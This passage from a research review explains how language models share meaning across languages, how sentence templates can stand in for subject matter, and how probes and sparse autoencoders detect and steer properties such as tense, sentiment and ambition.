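| language | another language | "large" in the new language |

The units for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts and still worked in French and Chinese. The researchers had to set the synonym units to about four times their natural strength before the answer changed. The circuits for the three languages were similar but not identical. Of the 27 units the researchers had classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in the simplified circuit for every language.

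The method treats attention as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues say that it therefore misses an important step here, in which the units for "opposite" seem to change where attention heads attend. This gap matters because finding antonyms in a list of ten words also depends on attention heads.

To see how widely the sharing extends, they compared the units active on paragraphs with those active on their French and Chinese translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and low in the first and last layers, where the model handles the tokens of a particular language. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

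### Does the shared meaning lean towards English?

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that the shared representation is closest to English. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to a representation from an earlier layer to show which token the model would write if it stopped there. As Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". The articles "du" and "le" did not appear in English first.

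They then had four models write 720 sentences each and checked how often the English equivalent of a word appeared first. The table gives the results for Mandarin, whose words can't be mistaken for English ones, unlike the Dutch word "water", which is spelled the same in English.

| Model | Main training languages | Mandarin words that passed through English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
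| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

Models trained on more languages relied less on English. Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models may rely on English more, but Aya relied on it least despite having half as many parameters as Llama. The choice of training languages therefore better explains the differences among these four models.

Nouns and verbs often passed through English, while prepositions, determiners and conjunctions rarely did in Aya and Llama. This looks like a difference between words with conceptual content and words with a grammatical role. Part of this difference may come from the measurement, since a word like "du" has no single English equivalent to look for.

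To steer the model, the researchers computed a direction for a topic, such as animals, from sentences in one language, and added it to the model's activations while it wrote in another. Directions from English generally worked better than directions from the language the model was writing in. This is further evidence that the representation is not neutral between languages, because the source language should make little difference to a neutral one.

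This finding is compatible with the averaging experiment. Suppose that the representations of "book" in German, Russian and Spanish are all closest to the English word. Their average would be too, and the model could still translate it into Chinese. A representation can therefore be shared across languages without being equally close to all of them. The logit lens alone can't show whether a representation is closer to English, because it always produces a token, and the token nearest to a neutral meaning may be the English one. But this limitation can't explain the advantage of English in steering.

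Lindsey and colleagues similarly report that Claude's units for "large" respond in many languages but often promote the English word more directly than its equivalents in other languages, which makes English the default output. Feucht and colleagues also expect the representations they call language-agnostic to lean towards English.

### Arithmetic with meanings and spellings

The weights of the copying heads can also separate meaning from spelling within a single representation, as Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) showed in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*. What a head can copy depends on the product *OV*, where *V* is the matrix that produces its value vectors and *O* holds its output weights. For the 80 best concept heads in Llama-2-7B, they added these products together:

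*L* = *O*₁*V*₁ + *O*₂*V*₂ + … + *O*₈₀*V*₈₀

They call *L* the concept lens. The token lens is the same sum over the 80 best token heads. They tested both lenses with analogies. If the difference between the vectors for a capital and its country is always the same, then Athens − Greece + China should give Beijing.

This can fail without a lens. Suppose, for example, that a representation has three numbers: one for the country, one for whether the word names a capital, and one for the position of the word's first letter in the alphabet.

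| Word | Country | Capital | First letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Athens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Beijing | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Athens − Greece + China gives (2, 1, −3). The nearest word is Athens, at a distance of 4.1, while Beijing is 5 away. Without the third number, the result is (2, 1), which matches Beijing exactly. A concept lens should have a similar effect by reducing the influence of spelling.

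In Llama-2-7B, the concept lens raised accuracy from 47 to 80 percent. The model only had to choose among the words in the same task, which is easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary. For capitals, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model itself was when given five examples. The token lens did better on changes in word form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither lens beat the sum of all the model's heads.

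The word "subspaces" in the title is a little too strong. A true subspace would leave out some directions, but the lenses keep all 4,096. Accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers kept only the 256 strongest, but it did not improve, as Feucht points out in the slides. The analogies also test only what the model encodes. The evidence that it uses the two kinds of information separately comes from the ablations and the patching.

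### Where grammar fits

None of these experiments was designed to separate meaning from grammar. When a concept head copies "nurses", it may copy the plural along with the meaning, and translating the word into Chinese wouldn't reveal this, because Chinese nouns usually have the same form in the singular and plural. A better test would be to patch the Spanish "niños" into a prompt whose answer should be an Italian noun, and check whether the answer is plural. Even a plural answer would not show that the plural is a concept, since models also share grammatical number across languages.

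Analogies between singular and plural nouns, such as "cow" and "cows", worked with both lenses, while analogies between verb forms, such as "search" and "searches", worked only with the token lens. Feucht, Wallace and Bau suggest that the verb forms have more to do with agreement than with meaning. That is plausible, because "cows" describes something different from "cow", whereas the "es" in "searches" only matches the verb to its subject. But the token lens may respond to the added letters rather than to agreement. Testing verb forms such as "is" and "are", which don't share the spelling pattern of "searches" and "search", would help to distinguish these explanations.

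## Sentence patterns that stand in for subject matter

A model may be able to answer a question without using its meaning. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) tests whether models sometimes rely on a question's grammar instead. It reports that a model correctly answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same sequence of parts of speech. If grammar produced the second answer, it may also have helped produce the first, and the correct answer would then be weaker evidence that the model knows geography.

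### Templates, domains and five versions of a prompt

A syntactic template is a sequence of part-of-speech tags that occurs often in a body of text. The template of "Where is Paris located?" is adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. The domain is the subject area of a question, such as geography or cuisine. Shaib and colleagues call a template spuriously predictive of a domain when it is much more common there than in the data as a whole:

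*P*(template | domain) ≫ *P*(template)

Suppose 30 percent of the geography questions in a training set have the Paris template, but only 1 percent of all questions do. A model could then guess from the template that the answer is a place. The guess would usually be right on similar data, but wrong for a question about food with the same template.

The researchers wrote five versions of each prompt to find out what a model relies on. The right-hand column shows an incomplete statement from their main experiment. X is a name, and the model has to supply the next name.

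| Version | Change | Question | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact | none | Where is Paris located? | X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with |
| synonym | similar words | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | X is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to |
| antonym | opposite words | Where is Paris undefined? | X is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with |
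| disfluent | random words with the same tags | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | X operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under |
| paraphrase | new template, same meaning | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between X and |

### One template for each relation

In ordinary training data, a template is rarely used for only one topic. Shaib and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which each relation, such as a place's country, a person's occupation or the genre of a work, has its own template. The dataset's 21,606 examples come from a knowledge base derived from Wikipedia and cover 17 relations and 10,225 subjects. The researchers used it to fine-tune (train further) the open OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

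The statements are deliberately vague. The one for countries uses "a fundamental association" because a phrase like "is located in" would reveal the domain.

The in-domain test uses a relation's own template. The cross-domain test puts the same pair of names into another relation's template. For example, a place and its country might appear in the genre template, and the country still counts as the right answer. The table gives in-domain accuracy, then cross-domain accuracy, for the instruction-tuned models.

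| Version | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| synonym | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| antonym | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| disfluent | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| paraphrase | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

Using another relation's template cut accuracy on exact prompts by about half, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. The base models gave similar results, and at 13B their accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.37. The models had learned to connect the form of a statement with a relation.

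The cross-domain answers were less clearly mistakes. The statement leaves out which relation it is about, so its form is the best clue available, and training had taught the models to use it. In one example, the 7B model completed "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding" with "province" instead of "Spain". That statement's form belonged to the relation "instance of" (what kind of thing something is), for which "province" is a sensible type of answer. The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat form as a sign of subject matter, but it is much weaker evidence that form overrides the meaning of a clear question.

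### Does the template explain the nonsense answer?

In-domain, the models scored almost as high on the antonym prompts as on the exact ones, and Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning. But the antonym statement in the table does not reverse the original, because to "lack a superficial detachment" is more or less to be attached. It also keeps the words "is", "to", "a" and "with" in their places, whereas the disfluent statement keeps only "to". The models may have been responding to these words rather than to the sequence of parts of speech.

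Disfluent prompts test the template more cleanly because they preserve little else. The controlled results for these prompts conflict with the Paris example. Accuracy on nonsense prompts was at most 0.24 in-domain, and it was slightly higher when the template belonged to the wrong relation. The template therefore doesn't seem to explain the few correct answers to these prompts.

A simpler explanation is that models have memorised pairs of names. "Paris" and "France" occur together so often that "Paris" alone may make "France" the most likely answer. Shaib and colleagues answer this objection by setting out what different explanations predict.

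| Explanation | Exact | Synonym | Antonym and disfluent | With another domain's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model has learned the task | high | high | low | little change |
| memorised pair of names | high | high | high | little change |
| memorised prompt | high | low | low | not informative |
| words linked to a domain | high | high | low | low |
| template linked to a domain | high | high | high | low |

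The OLMo-2 result lies somewhere between a link to words and a link to templates. Memorised pairs can't account for all of it, because the model gave far fewer correct answers for the same names when the template changed. It doesn't quite match the last row either, since antonym prompts scored high and disfluent ones low. The Paris example alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because that would require asking about Paris in other templates.

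A model's answer may also depend on memory and phrasing together. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models statements that contradicted facts the models had memorised, such as a country's capital. Changing only the phrasing of the question shifted how much a model relied on memory by up to 80 percentage points. Models generally favoured the memorised answer more when they were larger or the name was more frequent, and Paris is among the most frequent place names.

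### Released models

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in models they had not fine-tuned. They used prompts from FlanV2, a training collection built by inserting examples into a fixed set of templates. The table gives in-domain and cross-domain accuracy on one task, labeling tweets as positive, negative or neutral.

| Version | OLMo-2-7B | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
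| synonym | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.69 / 0.36 | 0.33 / 0.33 |
| antonym | 0.46 / 0.33 | 0.50 / 0.14 | 0.67 / 0.22 |
| disfluent | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.83 / 0.56 |
| paraphrase | 0.59 / 0.24 | 0.75 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.67 |

The researchers used "in-domain" in a different sense here, based on each model's answers, because they didn't know exactly which examples and templates the model had been trained on. A combination of a tweet and an exact template counted as in-domain if the model labelled the tweet correctly, and as cross-domain if it didn't. The synonym test then compares light rewordings of prompts the model got right with light rewordings of prompts it got wrong. Performance is likely to be lower on the second group, whatever caused the original failures.

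OLMo-2's paraphrase scores support this concern. Accuracy fell by 0.35 on paraphrases, almost as much as the 0.37 for synonyms, even though a problem caused by the original template should shrink when a paraphrase removes that template.

The scores are also erratic. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4o scored 0.89 on in-domain nonsense prompts but only 0.44 on synonyms. Llama 4's in-domain scores for the tweets are all multiples of one sixth and its cross-domain scores are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests they come from very few prompts. Some antonym prompts listed the three possible labels, so a model could work out the task without using the rest of the sentence.

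On the second task, Llama 4's scores barely changed across domains (0.84 and 0.81 for synonyms, 0.60 and 0.56 for nonsense). Shaib and colleagues interpret this as memorisation. If so, the model must have memorised the dataset's examples, since the task doesn't depend on well-known pairs of names. Shaib and colleagues also call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these data. The results show that released models are sensitive to how a prompt is phrased, but not that the prompt's part-of-speech pattern is the cause.

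The researchers also found that links between form and subject can affect whether a model refuses a harmful request.

### Tracing a pattern to its training data

Stronger evidence that a model has learned a misleading pattern comes from changing the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chunky Post-Training* with Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all of its training data. About 250 of the training examples reject false claims in questions about inventions, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The finished model also rejected true claims in questions of the same form. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod.

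When the researchers trained models on fewer of these examples, or added examples that accepted true inventions, the models rejected true claims less often and still rejected more than 90 percent of the false ones. The training examples therefore cause the error. However, they share the words "when" and "invent" as well as a grammatical pattern, so the models may be responding to a phrase rather than to the grammatical pattern.

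A second experiment changed only the style of the prompt. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions to resemble Tülu 3's training examples for extracting data from text, which ask for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70 percent shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14 percent. The rewording had very little effect on Qwen2-7B, which had different training data.

These errors also show that sentence patterns can make a model seem to know less than it does, as well as more. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. Anyone scoring only the "no" would have concluded that the model couldn't add.

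The Tülu 3 experiment supports more varied training data as a remedy. Zewe reports in MIT News that Shaib and colleagues have not yet tested remedies but may try adding a wider variety of templates. They also plan to study reasoning models, which their templates study left out.

### Keeping grammar out of a test for ambition

Probes can make the same kind of error as models. If every example of ambition began with "I want to" and every other example described someone in the third person, a probe could score perfectly by detecting only grammatical person, a linguistic feature, while appearing to detect the concept of ambition.

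In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to keep sentence patterns from standing in for subject matter when they built probes for four concepts.

| Concept | Working definition, shortened | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| ambition | wanting to achieve a goal or higher status by one's own efforts | 11,854 |
| investigation | systematic inquiry to uncover facts or solve a problem | 8,296 |
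| democracy | government in which the people hold power, with equal rights and accountable leaders | 10,270 |
| envy | resentment of an advantage that someone else has and one wants | 15,350 |

They started with 30,000 short passages from old books, chosen without regard to any of the concepts. For each passage, they had GPT-4o write two new ones, one with the concept and one without it, and told it to keep the original's subject-verb order but change the meaning.

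| Role | Text |
|---|---|
| frame | "I want the girls to understand this," said Miss Anstice with decision. |
| ambition present | "I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently. |
| ambition absent | "I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty. |

All three have a quoted first-person statement, a verb of communication, a name and a description of the speaker's manner, so this structure doesn't indicate a passage's label.

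GPT-4o sometimes wrote a passage that didn't fit its intended label, so the researchers also used GPT-4o as a classifier to relabel every passage, based on the concept's definition. They kept only pairs whose new labels were opposite. Without this step, some frames might have produced two examples of ambition and others none, and the frame would again have predicted the label. They also removed passages containing forms of the concept's name or a close synonym, such as "ambitious" or "aspire". Compared with human labels, the classifier was 98 percent accurate for ambition and 92 or 93 percent for the other concepts.

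The matching is not exact. In the example, Sarah needs other people to do something, as Miss Anstice does, while Jake aims to do something himself. This grammatical difference could be common, because people usually express ambition as a plan for themselves. Abdelwahab and colleagues checked samples by eye but did not measure how closely the passages followed their frames. Training a probe on part-of-speech tags alone would show how well grammar still predicts the labels.

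### Accuracy by layer

The researchers trained linear probes on seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of test passages that the probes classified correctly from Llama-3-8B's representation of the last token. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

| Layer | Ambition | Investigation | Democracy | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
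| 1 | 81 | 83 | 79 | 84 |
| 15 | 91 | 90 | 96 | 95 |
| 32 (last) | 92 | 92 | 95 | 94 |

At layer 0, before the model has combined any words, accuracy is close to 50 percent, as one would expect, because the last token is often just a full stop or a quotation mark. A single layer raises it to about 80 percent.

Abdelwahab and colleagues used two kinds of control to test whether the probes learn the concepts on their own. In the first, they compressed each representation before training. With 40 numbers instead of 4,096, the ambition probe still reached 84 percent accuracy at the last layer. In the second, they trained probes on random labels or on representations of random tokens, and accuracy fell to about 50 percent at every layer.

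These controls make it unlikely that the probes succeed by memorising their training examples. They do not show that the probes detect a concept rather than its typical vocabulary, because random tokens remove both, and random labels are unrelated to either.

Another test at layer 0 shows this problem most clearly. When the researchers averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a passage, the ambition probe reached 87 percent, within five points of the last-token probe at the final layer. Like the GloVe test of the BLiMP pairs, this probe can use only which words a passage contains. The frames control for grammar to some extent, but word choice alone still predicts most of the labels.

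Vocabulary is only partly a confound, since a writer has to express ambition in some words, and "reach a million followers" is a fair way to do it. But a probe that responds to "milestone" or "excel" could miss ambition expressed in plainer language. The instructions told GPT-4o to make the concept obvious, which probably made this more likely.

A classifier trained on the text alone is a useful comparison. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) probed for how much thinking a question demands. Its probes reached about 90 percent accuracy, and classifiers based on shallow features of the wording scored substantially lower. For the ambition probes, the closest equivalent to such a baseline is the averaged layer-0 vectors, and the gap between the baseline and the probes is small.

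### Following a concept through a story

A second experiment used longer texts. For each concept, GPT-4o wrote 50 stories of 32 sentences, with three ten-sentence paragraphs joined by two transition sentences. Only the transition sentences contained the concept. Abdelwahab and colleagues applied the probe after every word and counted an output above 0.5 as a detection.

The ambition probe's output, averaged over the 50 stories, rose above 0.5 in the transitions and fell below it in the paragraphs. A probe trained on earlier short passages could therefore detect when the concept appeared and disappeared in a longer text. The researchers could also run several probes at once. In one sentence that implied both ambition and investigation, the probes for these concepts responded to different parts.

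Probes that used the average of all the tokens so far did not follow these changes, and Abdelwahab and colleagues conclude that the models do more than collect words. But the comparison puts the average at a disadvantage. The transitions are the 11th and 22nd sentences, so even at its end, a transition makes up only about one eleventh or one twenty-second of the averaged text. A fairer comparison would average only the words in the current sentence. If probes using that average also followed the changes, vocabulary could explain the result.

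The best layer for following a concept varied widely between concepts and models. In Llama-3-8B, it was layer 7 for democracy, 10 for envy, 13 for ambition and 31 for investigation. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was layer 12 for both democracy and investigation. The researchers chose each best layer using the same stories they used to show the results, so the probes would probably do somewhat worse on new stories.

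### Would the probes work as monitors?

Abdelwahab and colleagues want to use such probes to monitor models while they run. Applying a probe takes very little compute, and researchers can reuse a dataset to train probes on any model whose activations they can read. SAEs take much more compute to train, and users cannot choose in advance which concepts the latents will represent. Asking another language model to check the text also takes a lot of compute, and would miss anything that a model represents but doesn't write.

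A monitor has to work on text that differs from its training examples, and other concept probes have often failed at this. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that, in artificially dishonest models, a direction for honesty separated the two classes almost perfectly on the original questions, with an AUC of at least 0.9997. On paraphrased questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, little better than chance.

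The wording of the training examples can also determine a probe's direction. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, keeping the task the same, and computed a direction for each of the 36 combinations. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different wordings.

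Wording could even reverse a conclusion. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between a model's size and its score was 0.94 with one wording and −0.82 with another. Noël recommends using many prompts, whereas most studies use one. The ambition probes do better here because their thousands of frames vary the phrasing. But all their training passages come from one generator with one set of instructions, and Abdelwahab and colleagues warn that accuracy on such data may not carry over to new text.

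Grammar may affect how well a model encodes a fact, as well as how well a probe can read it, so failure on reworded text isn't always due to the probe. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to true and false statements, translated them or changed their word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have." They then trained new probes on the altered statements, so the probes didn't have to transfer from one wording to another. True and false statements still became harder to separate as the text became less like ordinary training data. This happened in all four model families, even for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

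Even a reliable ambition probe would show only that a model encodes the concept, not that it uses it. Abdelwahab and colleagues leave the question of causal influence to future work. The ambition also belonged to characters such as Jake in the passages and stories the models read, so detecting it does not show that a model has ambitions of its own.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the units that produce the signal a probe reads and reports that researchers can steer them separately from the units that generate text. This is a reason to distinguish detecting a concept from influencing the output. To test whether the ambition probe's direction influences the output, researchers could remove it while the model continues a story about Jake, then check whether Jake becomes less driven while the grammar stays intact.

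## Steering tense, voice, sentiment and topic

Steering a model to remove ambition from a story about Jake is informative only if little else in the story changes. Most steering experiments measure only the intended change, such as the one in which suppressing neurons for Texas made Llama name another state's capital. To learn whether a model's grammar can change without its content, or the reverse, researchers have to measure several properties whenever they steer one of them.

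### Latents for 18 linguistic properties

In *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) searched Llama-3.1-8B for latents that match 18 linguistic properties. These range from phonetics (speech sounds) through word endings and sentence structure to pragmatics (how context affects meaning), which includes politeness. For each property, they wrote a few example sentences, had an OpenAI model generate the rest, and corrected them all by hand.

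Most sentences have two control sentences that lack the property. For example, the controls for "The books on the shelf are all about history" are the ungrammatical "The book on the shelf are all about history" and the grammatical "The book on the shelf is all about history".

Their first score, Feature Representation Confidence (FRC), measures how closely a latent's activity matches the presence of a property. If *p*₁ is the share of sentences with the property on which the latent is active, and *p*₀ is the share of controls on which it is active, then

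sufficiency = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)

necessity = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

FRC = 2 · sufficiency · necessity / (sufficiency + necessity)

If a latent is active on 80 percent of sentences with a metaphor and 10 percent of the controls, its sufficiency is 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78, its necessity is 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.88, and its FRC is 0.82. The actual metaphor latent had about the same FRC, the lowest of the 18. Eight latents scored a perfect 1, including those for past tense, causality and vowels.

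These scores are probably too high, because Jing and colleagues chose the latents using the same sentences they scored them on and ignored weak activations on the controls. The phonetic results also need careful interpretation, because a text model receives no sound. A latent for vowels or "s"-like sounds may be responding to surface form, such as letters or phonetic symbols.

The revised version, *LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025), leaves out the sound-related properties and covers 145 English and Chinese ones, with 50 sentence pairs for each. Its average FRC is between 0.64 and 0.86, depending on language and level of description. These averages include up to three latents per property rather than one representative one, which may account for some of the drop.

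*LinguaLens* also compares the latents for 24 properties that occur in both English and Chinese. The two languages shared more latents for semantics and pragmatics than for morphology and syntax, as expected from the translation test. But only two of the 24 properties were morphological, and Chinese words have few grammatical endings, so the result may not hold for a pair such as English and Spanish. In a study of concepts, *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Zou, Jiao and Hu report latents for cultural knowledge that stay the same across paraphrases and task formats.

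### Detecting the past tense without controlling it

The other score, Feature Intervention Confidence (FIC), measures whether a latent controls the property in the model's output. Jing and colleagues set a latent's activation to 10 to strengthen the property and to 0 to remove it. People could not easily see the effect of changing a single latent, so GPT-4o compared each output with an unsteered one and judged which showed the property more. Random latents from the same layer served as the control.

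With *T* as the success rate for the chosen latent and *R* as the rate for random latents, the two effects are

strengthening = (*T* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

removal = (*T* − *R*) / *T*

FIC combines the two effects the way FRC combines sufficiency and necessity. For politeness, strengthening succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for random latents, and removal succeeded 44 percent, compared with 20 percent for random latents. The effects are 0.28 / 0.68 = 0.41 and 0.24 / 0.44 = 0.55, so the FIC is 0.47.

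| Property | FRC | Strengthening (random latents) | Removal (random latents) | FIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| past tense | 1.00 | 12% (4%) | 48% (44%) | 0.08 |
| linking verb, such as "seem" | 0.92 | 52% (24%) | 48% (40%) | 0.23 |
| causality | 1.00 (another latent) | 32% (20%) | 40% (36%) | 0.12 |
| simile | 0.92 | 72% (52%) | 48% (52%) | 0.07 |
| politeness | 0.98 | 60% (32%) | 44% (20%) | 0.47 |

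The past-tense latent detected the past tense perfectly but barely controlled it. In 50 trials per condition, strengthening worked in six outputs, compared with two for random latents, and removal worked in 24, compared with 22. These differences could easily be chance. The simile latent did worse than random latents at removal. Its FIC is still positive because the researchers halve negative effects and drop the minus sign, so a failed removal counts as a weak success.

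In these scores, features of meaning do not consistently rank above or below features of grammar. Politeness and causality can both stay the same when the wording changes, but politeness has the highest FIC, while causality scores lower than linking verbs.

Steering also has side effects that FIC does not measure. When a user asked the model for a story about itself, the unsteered model replied, "I'm not a story, I'm a bot." With the past-tense latent turned up, the reply used more past-tense verbs but stopped making sense. It began "I was asked for the story" and then broke into fragments such as "They: told:".

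In another example, the model was asked for a sentence about winter and wrote "The wind blows snow into my eyes as I trudge through the blizzard." With the simile latent set to zero, it wrote "The winter sky was cold. The ice was hard under his boots." Jing and colleagues point out that the second version is less vivid. It also switches from present to past tense and from first to third person. A single pair of outputs cannot show that the latent caused each of these changes, since the model might have written a different sentence anyway.

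### Four properties in every sentence

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured side effects systematically by labelling every sentence for two linguistic features, voice and tense, and two concepts, sentiment and domain (subject area). They generated more than 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that builds sentences by making random choices.

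| Sentence | Voice | Tense | Sentiment | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings. | active | present | positive | science |
| Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land. | active | past | negative | fantasy |
| The event was explained in the recent report. | passive | past | neutral | news |

Sentiment has three values and domain has four, including "other", so there are 11 values in all. The models were Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

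The researchers also controlled how often two values occurred together, in most experiments science and positive sentiment. At a correlation of 0, whether a sentence is about science doesn't help predict its sentiment. At a correlation of 1, science sentences are always positive and no others are, so it is impossible to determine from the data which of the two properties a method has found. Correlations in between resemble the links between sentence patterns and subject matter in real training data.

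Mueller and colleagues varied only the data used to train the SAEs and probes, and tested them on sentences without the correlation. An SAE that had merged "science" and "positive" into one latent would therefore do poorly on the test. They compared several types of SAE, including three that they also used for steering:

- ReLU SAEs penalise the total size of the activations, like the SAE described at the start.
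- Top-K SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest activations, here 128, and set the rest to zero.
- Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) learn from the difference between the representations of two sentences.

### Disentanglement and completeness

A latent can be too broad, responding to several properties, or too narrow, capturing only part of one. Two scores measure these problems separately. Both are computed from a table of how important each latent is for predicting each property.

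Disentanglement describes one latent. Its importances for the four properties are scaled so that they add up to 1, and the score is

*D* = 1 + *P*₁·log₄ *P*₁ + *P*₂·log₄ *P*₂ + *P*₃·log₄ *P*₃ + *P*₄·log₄ *P*₄

where a property with zero importance adds nothing. Suppose a latent has an importance of 0.9 for tense, 0.1 for voice, and 0 for sentiment and domain. The tense term is 0.9 × log₄ 0.9 = −0.068, and the voice term is 0.1 × log₄ 0.1 = −0.166, so *D* = 1 − 0.234, or about 0.77. A latent that matters only for tense would score 1, and one that matters equally for all four properties would score 0.

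Completeness applies the same formula to one property and all the latents, with the number of latents as the base of the logarithm. A property that depends on a single latent scores 1. If an SAE had 100 latents and tense depended equally on ten of them, completeness would be 0.5.

In both models, disentanglement was high, meaning that most latents tracked only one property. Completeness was relatively low, meaning that each property was spread over many latents. To estimate how many, Mueller and colleagues trained probes that could use only a limited number of latents. For most types of SAE, the probes improved little beyond about ten latents, but with ReLU SAEs they were still improving at 50.

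A property may need several latents because it is varied. "Science", for example, covers many subjects, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that a single direction may not capture such a concept. This explanation is less convincing for voice, which is only active or passive here and can be recognized from a few word patterns.

### Probes compared with SAEs

The researchers also measured how well the single best latent for each value matched that value's presence in the test sentences. Probes trained on labelled sentences did much better than any SAE, as expected, because SAEs are trained without labels. The probes kept this advantage at low and moderate correlations. Most methods, including the probes, got worse at correlations above about 0.5.

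Mueller and colleagues repeated this test with past tense and passive voice as the correlated pair, instead of science and positive sentiment. Probes were again the most accurate by far, but their performance fell sharply at a correlation of 0.9. Two linguistic features can therefore be as hard to separate as two concepts when they nearly always occur together. SAEs trained on large amounts of ordinary text recovered the past tense far better than those trained on the generated sentences, especially in Gemma. For science and positive sentiment, the two kinds of training data gave similar results.

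### Measuring side effects

High disentanglement suggests that steering a latent should change only its own property. To test this, Mueller and colleagues picked one latent for each of the 11 values, using attribution scores similar to those in the circuit experiments. They then set it to five times its highest activation in the training data:

*h*′ = *h* + (5·*f*ₘₐₓ − *f*) *d*

Here *h* is the original representation, *f* is the latent's activation, *f*ₘₐₓ is its highest value in the training data, and *d* is the latent's direction. Probes on the model's last layer then measured the change in all four properties.

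selectivity = change in the target value / sum of the changes in the values of the other three properties

The formula ignores the direction of each change. It also leaves out other values of the same property, because making a sentence more positive has to make it less negative. A second score, independence, compares how much a value's own latent affects that value with how much the other properties' latents affect it combined.

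The table gives average selectivity, with the highest score for any latent in parentheses.

| SAE | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.25 (1.06) |
| Top-K | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.30 (0.61) | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.32 (1.01) |
| SSAE | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.62 (2.74) | 0.30 (0.75) | 0.25 (0.98) |

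A selectivity of 0.30 means that the side effects together are more than three times as large as the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine other values, so each is on average roughly 40 percent as large as the intended effect. A latent that changed every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14, so the typical latent is about twice as selective as that, but it still changes the other values considerably. Average independence was also low, from 0.21 to 0.42.

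Training the SAEs on more strongly correlated data made little difference, except that the SSAE in Pythia became more selective. The problem therefore does not seem to come mainly from confused training data. In a later version of the study, the researchers instead picked latents by their correlation with the labels. These latents were slightly more selective but still had side effects.

### Is grammar easier to steer than content?

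Steering raised the target value for both grammatical and content properties, and often changed unrelated properties. Mueller and colleagues plot each combination of latent and value, but report scores only as averages and maximums over all values. They draw no conclusion about whether linguistic features or concepts are easier to steer, so any answer has to rely on weaker evidence about each property.

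Steering with the past-tense latent in Llama-3.1-8B had almost no reliable effect on the output and made one reply incoherent. Single latents worked better in Brinkmann and colleagues' translation experiment, which did not measure sentiment or topic. Tense can apparently change without affecting other grammatical features, at least in translation, where the source sentence also constrains the content.

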